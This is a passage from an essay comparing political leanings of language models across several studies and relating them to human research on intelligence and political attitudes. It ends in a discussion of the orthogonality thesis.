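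The essay also dropped questions on which few people hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave wholly left-leaning answers 15.8% of the time and Claude never did.

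However, an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Two newer models graded the same answers for overall leaning. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least slightly left of centre, but only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 15.8% of Claude's answers as slightly left of centre and 81.1% as favouring neither side. GPT-5.5 therefore does seem to lean left, but more mildly than the 80% figure suggests. It also differs from Claude on the same questions, although both are among the more capable models of their time.

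### Writing tasks in Swedish

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's election of September 2026. They gave each model 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts, on each of 107 political proposals, rather than asking for its opinions. Each task had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated all 148,302 responses from 2 (supports the proposal only) to −2 (opposes it only). The researchers took the average rating of a model's responses to the neutral versions as its position.

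*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that Grok was the exception. Grok's positions correlated with those of the other models at 0.63 on average. The other five correlated with one another at about 0.85, calculated from the averages that Bruinsma and colleagues report.

Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. It scored 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, against an average of −0.03 for the others. Its scores also showed more support for deporting people with dual citizenship (1.55 against 0.68) and for life sentences for teenagers (1.07 against 0.36).

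These scores need some care, because the models tended to support whatever proposal they were writing about. No model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of its neutral responses. The other five models even supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.83 on average) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), which point in opposite political directions. Subtracting one score from the other removes the habit of agreeing:

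(support for a third legal gender − support for repeal) / 2

The result ranges from −2 (most conservative) to 2 (most liberal). On gender, the other models were close to neutral, at (0.83 − 0.79) / 2 = 0.02, and Grok was clearly conservative, at (−0.46 − 1.92) / 2 = −1.19.

Across all the issues with known party positions, however, Grok was as close to the centre-left Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates, with an average distance of 1.49 from each on the same scale. The other five models were also closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

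The distance measure also makes a neutral model look closer to moderate parties. The researchers coded a party's complete agreement or disagreement as 2 or −2 and its weaker agreement or disagreement as 1 or −1, with no code for neutrality. A model that scored 0 on everything would be at a distance of 2 from a party that always took the strongest position and 1 from a party that never did. A model may therefore be nearest to the Social Democrats more because of how that party answers than because of the model's own views.

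Claude was equally far from the parties at the two ends of parliament, the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats (1.72 from each). Grok was closer to the Sweden Democrats (1.57) than to the Left Party (1.92).

### Role-play in PoliticsBench

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a minimum wage or over AI cameras that track people in the street. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three models graded the responses on ten traits, and two of these graders, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also tested. Five traits, such as egalitarianism, counted toward the left, and five, such as respect for tradition, counted toward the right. The total score ranges from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

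Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, but its results varied so much between scenarios that this average is not statistically different from 0. Grok also has scores of −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere in the paper.

Zero may not be the right midpoint, though. When Khetan and Khetan tested the graders on a response written to be balanced, it averaged 15.5. Relative to that score, Grok is about 23 points to the right, a gap that its variation does not easily explain, while Claude, at 24.8, is only about 9 points to the left. One balanced response is weak evidence for a new midpoint, but it suggests that the graders made all the models look more left-wing than they were.

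Two of the ten traits also have more to do with manner than politics. Moral certainty counts as right-wing and "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing, so a blunt model will score further to the right than a cautious one with the same opinions. In the table of traits, Grok scores −17.8 and Claude 27.6, a gap of 45 points. Without those two traits, the scores would be about −10 and 21, so manner accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest comes from traits such as egalitarianism and individual responsibility.

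### Why the tests disagree about Grok

The same version of Grok, 4.3, leaned slightly left in the Post's test but stood apart to the right of the other models in the Swedish one. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok took a wholly right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, which agrees with the Swedish result on gender. But the Post also asked about conquering territory, banning labour unions and whether Russia is an ally, and an ordinary conservative might well give the "left-leaning" answer to all three. The Swedish test included 24 proposals on migration and crime, the subjects on which Grok differs most from the other models.

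Each test also measured something different. The Post recorded which side's arguments appeared in a very short answer, Bruinsma and colleagues recorded support for a proposal in a longer text, and PoliticsBench recorded the values a model expressed while playing a role. Grok could be to the right of other models on all three tests and still fall to the left of a test's midpoint if the question-writers had set that midpoint far enough to the right.

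Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, and was the most conservative model on PoliticsBench and on the Swedish issues that divided the models most. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that used more than 3,100 questions. Biased answers about elections from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* also reports a Financial Times analysis in which conversations with Grok moved users towards the centre-right, and conversations with GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left.

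In the same analysis, all the models, including Grok, drew people at the political extremes towards more moderate views, although Grok differed from the others in its direction. A single left-right score would not show this, as it did not show Grok 3's mixture of liberal answers on abortion and conservative ones on guns.

### Models from different countries

Developers in different countries work under different laws and for different customers, so their models offer another comparison. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models from several world regions to describe thousands of prominent people from recent history, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. A model that describes a dissident warmly and a party official coldly reveals something about its values, even though it was not asked a political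 question.

The models' assessments differed by region. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, as models did on the Political Compass Test. American models differed from one another too, especially in how favourably they described people associated with progressive causes.

In the Swedish study, by contrast, country of origin made little difference. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, yet their positions were close to those of Claude and Gemini. This fits Bladon and Bent's finding that Chinese and Western models differed over China while Qwen also moved to the American left. Chinese developers have obvious reasons to care how a model describes their government but few to care about Swedish parental leave, so on such subjects their models may simply reflect training data and methods that resemble everyone else's.

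Shared sources can also make models agree when nobody intends it. Miyazaki and Hall gave models the profiles of invented Japanese voters and asked which party each should vote for. When a voter had left-leaning views, all the models, including two versions of Grok, tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions on the relevant issues. The researchers trace this to the information available to the models. The pattern persisted in the most powerful models of March 2026.

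### What developers say they train for

Most large developers say they want a neutral model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Its test covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. A grader model looks for five faults:

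- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less neutral when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones.

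OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about the political ones. GPT-5 itself graded the responses and may miss a slant that it shares. A score for faults doesn't show which way the remaining bias leans, so it can fall while the average position stays left of centre. OpenAI told the Post in June 2026 that it could not replicate the newspaper's findings about GPT-5.5.

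Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a slightly different aim for Claude, to treat opposing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Its test gives a model pairs of requests, one from the left and one from the right, and compares the answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores on this test of 97% for Gemini, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

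Grok's high score is compatible with its conservative positions in Sweden, because a model can help both sides equally well and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Grok does both. When they asked for a text in favour of a proposal, Grok wrote one 93% of the time, and when they asked for a text against the proposal, it did so 97% of the time.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% by April 2026. The company rewards even-handed answers during training and adds written instructions on neutrality to every conversation on its website. The Post sent its questions directly to the models with its own instructions, so it probably tested Claude without Anthropic's. Such a test is better evidence of how training shaped a model than of what the public sees.

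The American government has made neutrality a condition of selling models to federal agencies. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies must apply it. Models should be truthful about facts and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

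Agencies had to write these principles into their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. The Department of Energy did so in May, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The word "intentionally" limits what the order can achieve. A developer can comply and still sell a model that leans left if the lean comes from web text and from example answers written without politics in mind. The guidance also requires little testing. Every seller must provide documents such as a usage policy, along with a way for users to report problems, but agencies can choose whether to ask for bias test results. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and does little to examine existing contracts.

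### What changes with the developer's intention

Google and OpenAI state nearly the same aim, yet Gemini presented both sides in 28 of 30 answers in the Post's test, and GPT-5.5 did so in 5. Results also vary by task. In the Swedish study, OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts most often. Most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini. But Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were the most likely to state a party preference. A developer can evidently train a model to be balanced in one kind of answer without making it balanced in others.

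The LessWrong essay suggests that greater capability will help models be even-handed, because a model needs some skill to notice its own slant and correct for it. It points out that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are more even-handed than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. If this is right, capable models may look more alike simply because they are better at following the same instruction to be neutral. A developer with another goal could then use the same skill to get a different result.

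Arya and the left-leaning half of Grok's answers are the best evidence that some views persist against a developer's wishes. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. Gab may only have added instructions to a model that somebody else had trained, which would leave most of that model's habits in place. A company that advertises conservative values may not have worked hard to train them into every answer. Rozado's experiment suggests that training on a few million tokens of suitable text would have moved either model much further, at least on a political test.

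One would expect this kind of persistence if training data sets a model's default views and changing them takes deliberate work on each subject. Grok fits that account. It is furthest from the other models on gender, migration and crime, subjects on which Musk's views are well known, and Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish study, sees those views in Grok's texts. If better reasoning kept models on the left, there would be no obvious reason for it to stop doing so on exactly these subjects.

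Grok's history is also hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability pulls models toward particular views. *How Chatbots became Political* cites an early test by Rozado in which Grok's "fun mode" was more liberal than the median model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* later gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The tests differ, so they can't show exactly how far Grok has moved. But its later versions are far more capable than the one Rozado tested, and they differ more from other developers' models on the subjects where xAI's owner wanted a difference.

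## Intelligence and political attitudes in people

If intelligence itself led to particular political views, more and less intelligent people should tend to differ in their politics. Psychologists have looked for such differences since at least 1950, when Theodor Adorno and colleagues reported in *The Authoritarian Personality* that the most ethnocentric people were on average less intelligent than the least ethnocentric. Later research has found that more intelligent people tend to be slightly more left-wing on social questions, such as how far people should defer to tradition and authority. On economic questions they are more right-wing on average, but this tendency is even weaker. The common summary that more intelligent people are more left-wing is therefore roughly right only about social questions.

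### How strong the links are

The best overall figures come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 67 samples with 84,017 people for right-wing social attitudes, and 23 samples with 27,011 people for prejudice. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2021) combined 20 results from 46,426 people on economic conservatism, defined as opposition to government intervention in markets and acceptance of economic inequality. Both used only scores on tests of cognitive ability.

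A negative correlation in the table means that people who score higher on ability tests tend to be less right-wing or less prejudiced. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in attitudes that is associated with ability. The last column is based on the assumption that ability and attitudes both follow a bell curve, and its value would be 50 if the two were unrelated.

| Attitude | Correlation with ability | Share of variation | Of 100 people in the more able half, number in the more right-wing or prejudiced half |
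|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −0.30 | 9% | 40 |
| All right-wing social attitudes | −0.20 | 4% | 44 |
| Prejudice | −0.19 | 3.6% | 44 |
| Conservatism | −0.13 | 1.7% | 46 |
| Economic conservatism | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that average views shift with ability but barely converge. If the relationship is linear with the same spread throughout, the views of equally able people have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.20²), or 0.98 times that of the whole population. People two standard deviations above the average in ability, roughly the top 2%, would on average be 0.4 standard deviations to the left, but they would disagree with each other almost as much as everybody else does. Leading language models agree far more closely than that on many questions, so a tendency like the one in people could not explain their agreement unless something amplified it.

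The true correlations may be somewhat weaker or stronger. One method of correcting for unpublished studies reduces the correlation for social attitudes from −0.20 to −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Random error in the tests makes correlations look weaker than they are, but Onraet and colleagues could not correct for it because the original studies reported too little about it.

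### What the scales and tests measure

The social attitudes in the larger meta-analysis are mostly authoritarianism, dogmatism and resistance to change. A typical authoritarianism scale measures support for submitting to authorities, keeping to traditional norms, and punishing people who break them. The blog Nintil accepts the meta-analysis's result but objects that these scales largely measure social conservatism and have little to do with conservatism as conservative thinkers describe it. Onraet and colleagues warn that their meta-analysis does not show that supporters of right-wing parties have lower cognitive ability.

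The link between intelligence and political attitudes also depends on the kind of ability tested. Scores on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, correlated at −0.23 with right-wing social attitudes and explained 5.3% of the variation in them. Scores on tests of solving unfamiliar problems correlated at −0.13 and explained 1.7%. PsyPost describes a study in which verbal intelligence had, on average, twice the influence of non-verbal intelligence on political attitudes and behaviour, even after the researchers allowed for education and upbringing.

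If people reasoned their way to liberal social views, one might expect skill with unfamiliar problems to predict those views better than vocabulary. Vocabulary depends heavily on what a person has read and heard, and people who read a lot may pick up the opinions of those who write a lot. Reasoning could still play a part, because a good vocabulary could help people follow political arguments, which rarely resemble puzzles with shapes and numbers. Personality is a third possible explanation, since openness to new experiences is associated with both liberal views and ability, and its link with ability is strongest for acquired knowledge.

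### Socially liberal, economically conservative

Two British studies show that a single left-right scale can mislead. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used a representative sample of 7,070 people born in 1970 who had taken ability tests at age 10. At 30, those who had scored higher were more antiracist, more socially liberal, more supportive of working women and more trusting of democratic politics.

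Deary and colleagues call this association strong, yet Onraet and colleagues report that single tests from the same study correlated with conservatism at only −0.10 to −0.18. Both descriptions can be fair, because Deary and colleagues combined the tests into one general factor and the attitudes into another, which removes much of the noise in the separate scores.

Lewis and Bates, in *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*, studied the economic views of people from the same 1970 cohort and from one born in 1958. In both cohorts, more intelligent children tended to become more economically conservative adults. Jedinger and Burger put the correlations at 0.19 for the 1970 cohort and 0.25 for the 1958 one, which means intelligence accounted for 3.6% and 6.3% of the variation in economic views. So more intelligent ten-year-olds from the 1970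 cohort tended to become adults who were more liberal about race and women's work and also more supportive of free markets.

On the Political Compass Test, that combination would put them towards the libertarian right. Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger language models were further towards the libertarian left. The two patterns match on the social axis but differ on the economic one. A theory that intelligence leads every mind towards the same political views would have to explain that difference.

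In the United States, the two tendencies can cancel out in party politics. Carl (2014), in *Verbal intelligence is correlated with socially and economically liberal beliefs*, where "economically liberal" means favouring free markets, found that people who identified as Republican had slightly higher verbal intelligence than those who identified as Democrat, by 2 to 5 IQ points. According to Bet On It's *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists*, Carl thinks libertarian Republicans, who favour both free markets and personal freedom, raise the party's average enough to outweigh the effect of its social conservatives. The same page quotes a 2008 study by Markus Kemmelmeier, in which students with higher verbal scores on a college entrance test tended to be more opposed to regulation (a standardised coefficient of 0.117) but less conservative in general (−0.088).

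Jedinger and Burger's average of 0.07 combines widely varying results. They estimate that 95% of similar future studies would find correlations between −0.16 and 0.29. The average was 0.14 in Scandinavia, Britain and Turkey, but only 0.02 in the United States. It was 0.13 in representative samples and zero among students and volunteers recruited online. Ability correlated with conservative answers about particular policies (0.11) but not with describing oneself as economically conservative (−0.01).

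Some studies therefore find a correlation with the opposite sign. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, reports that IQ correlated at 0.225 with social progressiveness and at 0.108 with economic progressiveness. The second figure contradicts the results from the British cohorts but is well within the range Jedinger and Burger would expect.

### Why the economic link is so weak

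Jedinger and Burger looked for the reasons in a survey of 3,375 Americans, which used a ten-word vocabulary test as a rough measure of ability. They estimated how ability related to income and to a need for certainty, and how each of these related to economic views. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of each path:

- through income: 0.31 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05, towards conservative views
- through need for certainty: −0.33 × 0.23 ≈ −0.08, away from conservative views

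More able people earned more, and people with higher incomes were more opposed to redistribution, perhaps because they would pay for it. More able people also had less need for certainty, which was associated with less conservative economic views. These two links work in opposite directions, so a country's overall correlation could depend on which is stronger there. Once the researchers controlled for income, need for certainty and a few other factors, ability had no detectable effect of its own.

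These are correlations, though, and the measure of the need for certainty is weak. The survey measured it by asking, for example, whether children should learn obedience or self-reliance, which is a question about social values. Americans who prefer obedience may simply support the economic policies of the party that shares their social views.

Another theory is that more intelligent people favour markets because they understand economics better. Scores on the researchers' knowledge test did not predict economic views after they controlled for the other variables, but only two of the test's eleven questions were about economics. The theory deserves a better test because, unlike the income explanation, it involves reasons for favouring markets that a language model could also learn.

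### Education and social class

More able people stay in education longer, and universities may make their students more liberal. Onraet and colleagues argue that education can't fully explain the link between ability and social attitudes. In several studies, the link remained after researchers controlled for education and social class, and other studies found it in children too young for university. Deary and colleagues found that educational qualifications accounted for part of the link in their British sample, but occupational class accounted for none of it.

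A study by Joshua Isen and colleagues suggests that university does more than mediate the link between ability and attitudes. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota families at ages 17, 24 and 29. Participants answered questions about topics such as obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline.

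At 17, intelligence was unrelated to these attitudes, and those who would later attend a four-year university were slightly more traditional than the rest. By 29, people who had never attended college had become slightly more traditional, regardless of intelligence. Those who had attended had become less traditional, and the more intelligent students had changed more. Among 3,291 parents from these families, intelligence was also strongly linked to these attitudes in those who had been to college, but only fairly weakly in those who had not.

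Able students may learn more thoroughly what their professors teach, including how to criticise the existing order. Another explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that able students are quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige at a university. But students were not randomly assigned to college, and people who skip it often marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional. The sample was also mostly white and from one region.

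The lack of a link at 17 also seems at odds with Onraet and colleagues' result for adolescents, whose ability scores correlated with right-wing attitudes at −0.32, the strongest correlation for any age group. Some of those studies tested ability in adolescence but measured attitudes years later. The questionnaires also differed, and a teenager can hold strict personal morals without wanting the state to punish others.

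### Comparing brothers and sisters

Parents are a further complication, because graduates may pass on both a large vocabulary and liberal opinions to their children, without either causing the other. *Parental Effect of Higher Education on Attitudes Towards Immigrants* found that people with highly educated parents viewed immigrants more favourably, and that going to university did not fully close the gap for those whose parents had not gone.

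Comparing siblings removes much of this problem. Suppose that a person's attitude depends on ability, on the family and on other things:

attitude = b × ability + family + other influences

Siblings who grow up together have the same family term, so subtracting one sibling's attitude from the other's removes it. Researchers can then estimate b, the effect of ability, by comparing the difference in the siblings' attitudes with the difference in their test scores.

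In *Predicting Political Beliefs with Polygenic Scores for Cognitive Performance and Educational Attainment*, Edwards and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to more than 300 biological and adoptive families. They measured IQ and calculated polygenic scores, which add up the tiny statistical associations between many genetic variants and a trait, in this case test performance or years of education. Each child inherits a random mix of their parents' variants, so a difference between full siblings' scores cannot come from their parents' class or politics.

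Both IQ and the polygenic scores predicted all six of the study's political scales. Within families, they predicted social liberalism and lower authoritarianism, and the result for IQ remained after the researchers controlled for socioeconomic differences. At least for social views, these within-family results are better evidence of a causal effect than comparisons between strangers.

A few hundred families is a small sample for effects this weak. The variants that raise test scores may also affect personality, including openness, so a polygenic score is not a pure measure of ability. A sibling with a higher score is also more likely to go to university, so the genetic difference could influence politics by the route Isen and colleagues describe. Even if ability were proven to affect political views, we still wouldn't know whether the abler sibling had better reasons or had just absorbed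 more of the surrounding culture.

### The norms of a place and time

Most of this research comes from a few rich countries. Of the 67 samples on right-wing attitudes, 48 were from the United States or Canada and 11 from Europe. The average correlation in the other eight was −0.14, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Onraet and colleagues discuss Michael Woodley's theory that more able people are better at seeing which beliefs their society rewards, and adjust their own accordingly. They would then be more liberal in liberal societies and more conservative in conservative ones. In a 1990 study of 100 white South African students, a conservative group at the time, the more able students were more conservative (a correlation of 0.20). This is weak support for the theory, because the result did not appear on every ability test in the study and, with only 100 students, the margin of error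 runs from about 0 to 0.38.

Changes over time support the same conclusion. The Journalist's Resource summarises Geoffrey Wodtke's work on the racial attitudes of white Americans. Those with high verbal scores generally gave more liberal answers about prejudice and racial equality, but high scorers born early in the 20th century had expressed views akin to "old-fashioned racism". High scorers also did not necessarily support policies to reduce racial inequality. If ability led people to see that racism is wrong, it seems to have done so mainly after the culture around them had begun to reject racism.

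Intelligent people may also be better at hiding unpopular views from a researcher. Onraet and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the questions are simple and almost anybody can guess the acceptable answer. They also point out that the link appears in young children, who tend to speak more freely. They add that the link is strongest in adolescence, when people care most about approval. This point is less convincing, because we would expect the same pattern if intelligent people were hiding their views to win approval.

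### Which groups people dislike

Researchers who study prejudice usually ask people about groups such as ethnic minorities, immigrants or gay people. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, asked a representative sample of 5,914 Americans about a wider range of groups. People with lower cognitive ability scores were more negative about groups that the public sees as liberal or unconventional, and about groups that people have little choice about belonging to. People with higher scores were more negative about groups seen as conservative and conventional (PsyPost's examples are Christians, the military and big business). People at both ends of the scale showed about the same amount of bias.

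Many people would still say that disliking somebody for their race is morally worse than disliking an institution for what it does, and Brandt and Crawford's distinction about choice partly reflects this. But their result means that a correlation of −0.19 between ability and "prejudice" depends on which groups researchers chose to include. A correlation between capability and fairness in language models could depend on the same kind of choice if the fairness test covered only groups that liberals tend to defend. Brandt also called the measure of ability "essentially a vocabulary test" (Medical Xpress, 2016), so the result may not hold for other kinds of ability.

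### When ability sharpens disagreement

Higher cognitive ability may also increase political division. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* used two national American surveys with about 9,000 respondents. People with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility towards groups on the other side of politics and more favouritism towards groups on their own. Cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning a first answer, did not predict this pattern.

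Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive ability predicts economic extremism* (2022) describes research by Chien-An Lin and Timothy Bates on three British samples, the largest with 11,563 people. People with higher cognitive ability held economic views further from the prevailing centre, in either direction. This divergence is the opposite of what one would expect if good reasoners all followed the best arguments to one conclusion. However, some of the divergence may be attenuation, if people who understand a question less well answer more randomly.

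Dan Kahan has offered the best-known explanation of why ability might polarise people. On Kahan's account, people want to hold the opinions that mark them as loyal members of their group, and those who reason well are better at finding grounds for such opinions. Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

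| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (75%) improved, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who didn't. The large number 223 makes the cream look effective, but people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the difference in rates.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. With this framing, strong numerical skills helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives with strong numerical skills disagreed more about what the figures showed than those with weak skills did.

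*Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics* (2017), by Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff, reports a similar pattern in an American national survey. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, liberals and conservatives with more education and scientific knowledge were further apart than those with less. The researchers found little polarisation on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. So knowledge seems to divide people mainly on subjects where political or religious groups have already taken sides.

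The experimental evidence has since weakened. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that liberals and conservatives usually start a study with different beliefs about the facts. When they controlled for these prior beliefs, ability no longer increased the effect of political identity, but it did fairly consistently increase the effect of the prior beliefs.

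This isn't necessarily irrational. Somebody with good reason to think that gun bans work should look closely at a table that suggests otherwise, and a skilled reader will find more possible faults in it. But two capable people who start from different beliefs can then read the same evidence and still disagree. Language models can also learn to argue for whatever position their training rewards, as the models in the study by Berdoz and colleagues did.

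### Does reflection change moral judgements?

People with high cognitive ability don't always think hard. Onraet and colleagues cite experiments by Scott Eidelman and colleagues in which people agreed more with conservative statements when alcohol, time pressure or a distracting task limited their thinking. Limiting thought in this way is the closest human counterpart to switching off a model's thinking mode. The results suggest that people give some conservative answers easily and revise them on reflection, but not that people who reflect for longer would keep moving left.

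Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) asked people to judge a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, using contraception. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one when they had two minutes to think, but not when they had to answer at once. This result is what we would expect if reflection helps people weigh reasons. However, later attempts to reproduce findings of this kind have had mixed results.

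Professional philosophers are perhaps the best test, since they spend years studying the arguments on each side of such questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them for *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of those asked, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), and 37% towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character). In the standard trolley problem, 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, 22% would push the man and 56% would not.

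Philosophers agree more on some practical questions. About 82% considered abortion in the first trimester permissible, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. This may not show that careful thought leads to liberal conclusions, because philosophers are mostly graduates of similar departments in a few countries, and people with conservative views may be less likely to enter the profession. On economic systems, 53% leaned towards socialism and 30% towards capitalism, even though more intelligent people tend slightly to favour free markets. The culture of the profession probably influences its members' politics more than their intelligence does.

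Expertise does not remove simple mistakes either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, even when they were encouraged to reflect and even among specialists in the subject. Language models are also sensitive to order. In Buchanan and Foster's investment experiment, written reasoning made most of the small models more sensitive to the order of the options.

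### How a model could copy the human correlation

Language models learn from what people write, so they could reproduce a link between ability and attitudes without doing any of the reasoning that might have caused it. Text contains clues about its author, such as vocabulary, spelling and knowledge of a subject. If well-informed authors more often express liberal social views, a model that predicts text well will learn that those views are more likely to follow a well-informed passage. A large model may pick up clues that a small one misses. Developers then use post-training to make the model consistently write like a careful, knowledgeable person, which may also lead it to express the opinions that usually accompany such writing.

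Even a weak human tendency could produce near-unanimous answers from models. With a correlation of 0.20, about 56 of every 100 people in the more able half of the population hold views in the more liberal half. A model that writes as a member of the more able half, and always gives the answer that is more likely for such a person, would give the liberal answer every time. Several models trained in the same way would agree completely, although the people they imitate are split 56 to 44. Real models do not follow this rule exactly, but Liu and colleagues found that small models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training answers.

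Copying of this kind explains models' social views better than their economic ones. If models reproduced only the link between ability and attitudes, they should be socially liberal and economically centrist or slightly right of centre, but most lean left on both social and economic questions. However, how much people write depends on more than their ability. Academics and journalists write a great deal, and Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training collection they studied.

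Some causes of human opinions have no direct counterpart in a model. A model has no income, so it can't come to oppose redistribution because it has become richer, though it can repeat the arguments of people who did. It also has no career or friendships that depend on its politics. The range of ability also differs, since nearly all adults who take a vocabulary test can understand a question about abortion, while the smallest language models may not.

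The Minnesota study is a more useful comparison because intelligence predicted how far students moved in the direction that college encouraged. More capable models may similarly learn more fully what post-training teaches. The comparison is limited because students choose their courses and can argue with their professors, while developers adjust a model's parameters directly. But it fits Bladon and Bent's finding that tuning moved most Chinese and Western models in opposite directions on disputes involving China.

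If models copy the human pattern, the direction should also depend on whose writing they learn from. The difference Gurgurov and colleagues found between English and Turkish is at least compatible with this. A model trained only on the writing of a society like white South Africa in the 1980s might become more conservative as it became more capable.

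## What the evidence says about the orthogonality thesis

If capable minds take many of their views from what they read and from what others reward, intelligence alone may not determine what they want. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a general claim of this kind: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to something else.

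The stock example is a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might not be able to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

### Three claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of quite different strength, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

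| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any final goal | An argument that rules such agents out |
| Equal ease | Building an intelligent agent with one goal is about as easy as building one with another | Some goals costing far more effort or ability than others |
| Independence | Current training methods leave a model's goals independent of its capability | A correlation between capability and goals |

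Bostrom defends only the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He notes in a footnote that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. He even expects simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to build in than human values.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, also describes a stronger form of the possibility claim. If aliens offered you a fortune for every paperclip you made, you would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. On the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason about how to make them just as well, without being twisted or inefficient. This claim is about how the finished agent works, so it could be true even if developers found some goals much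 harder to train than others.

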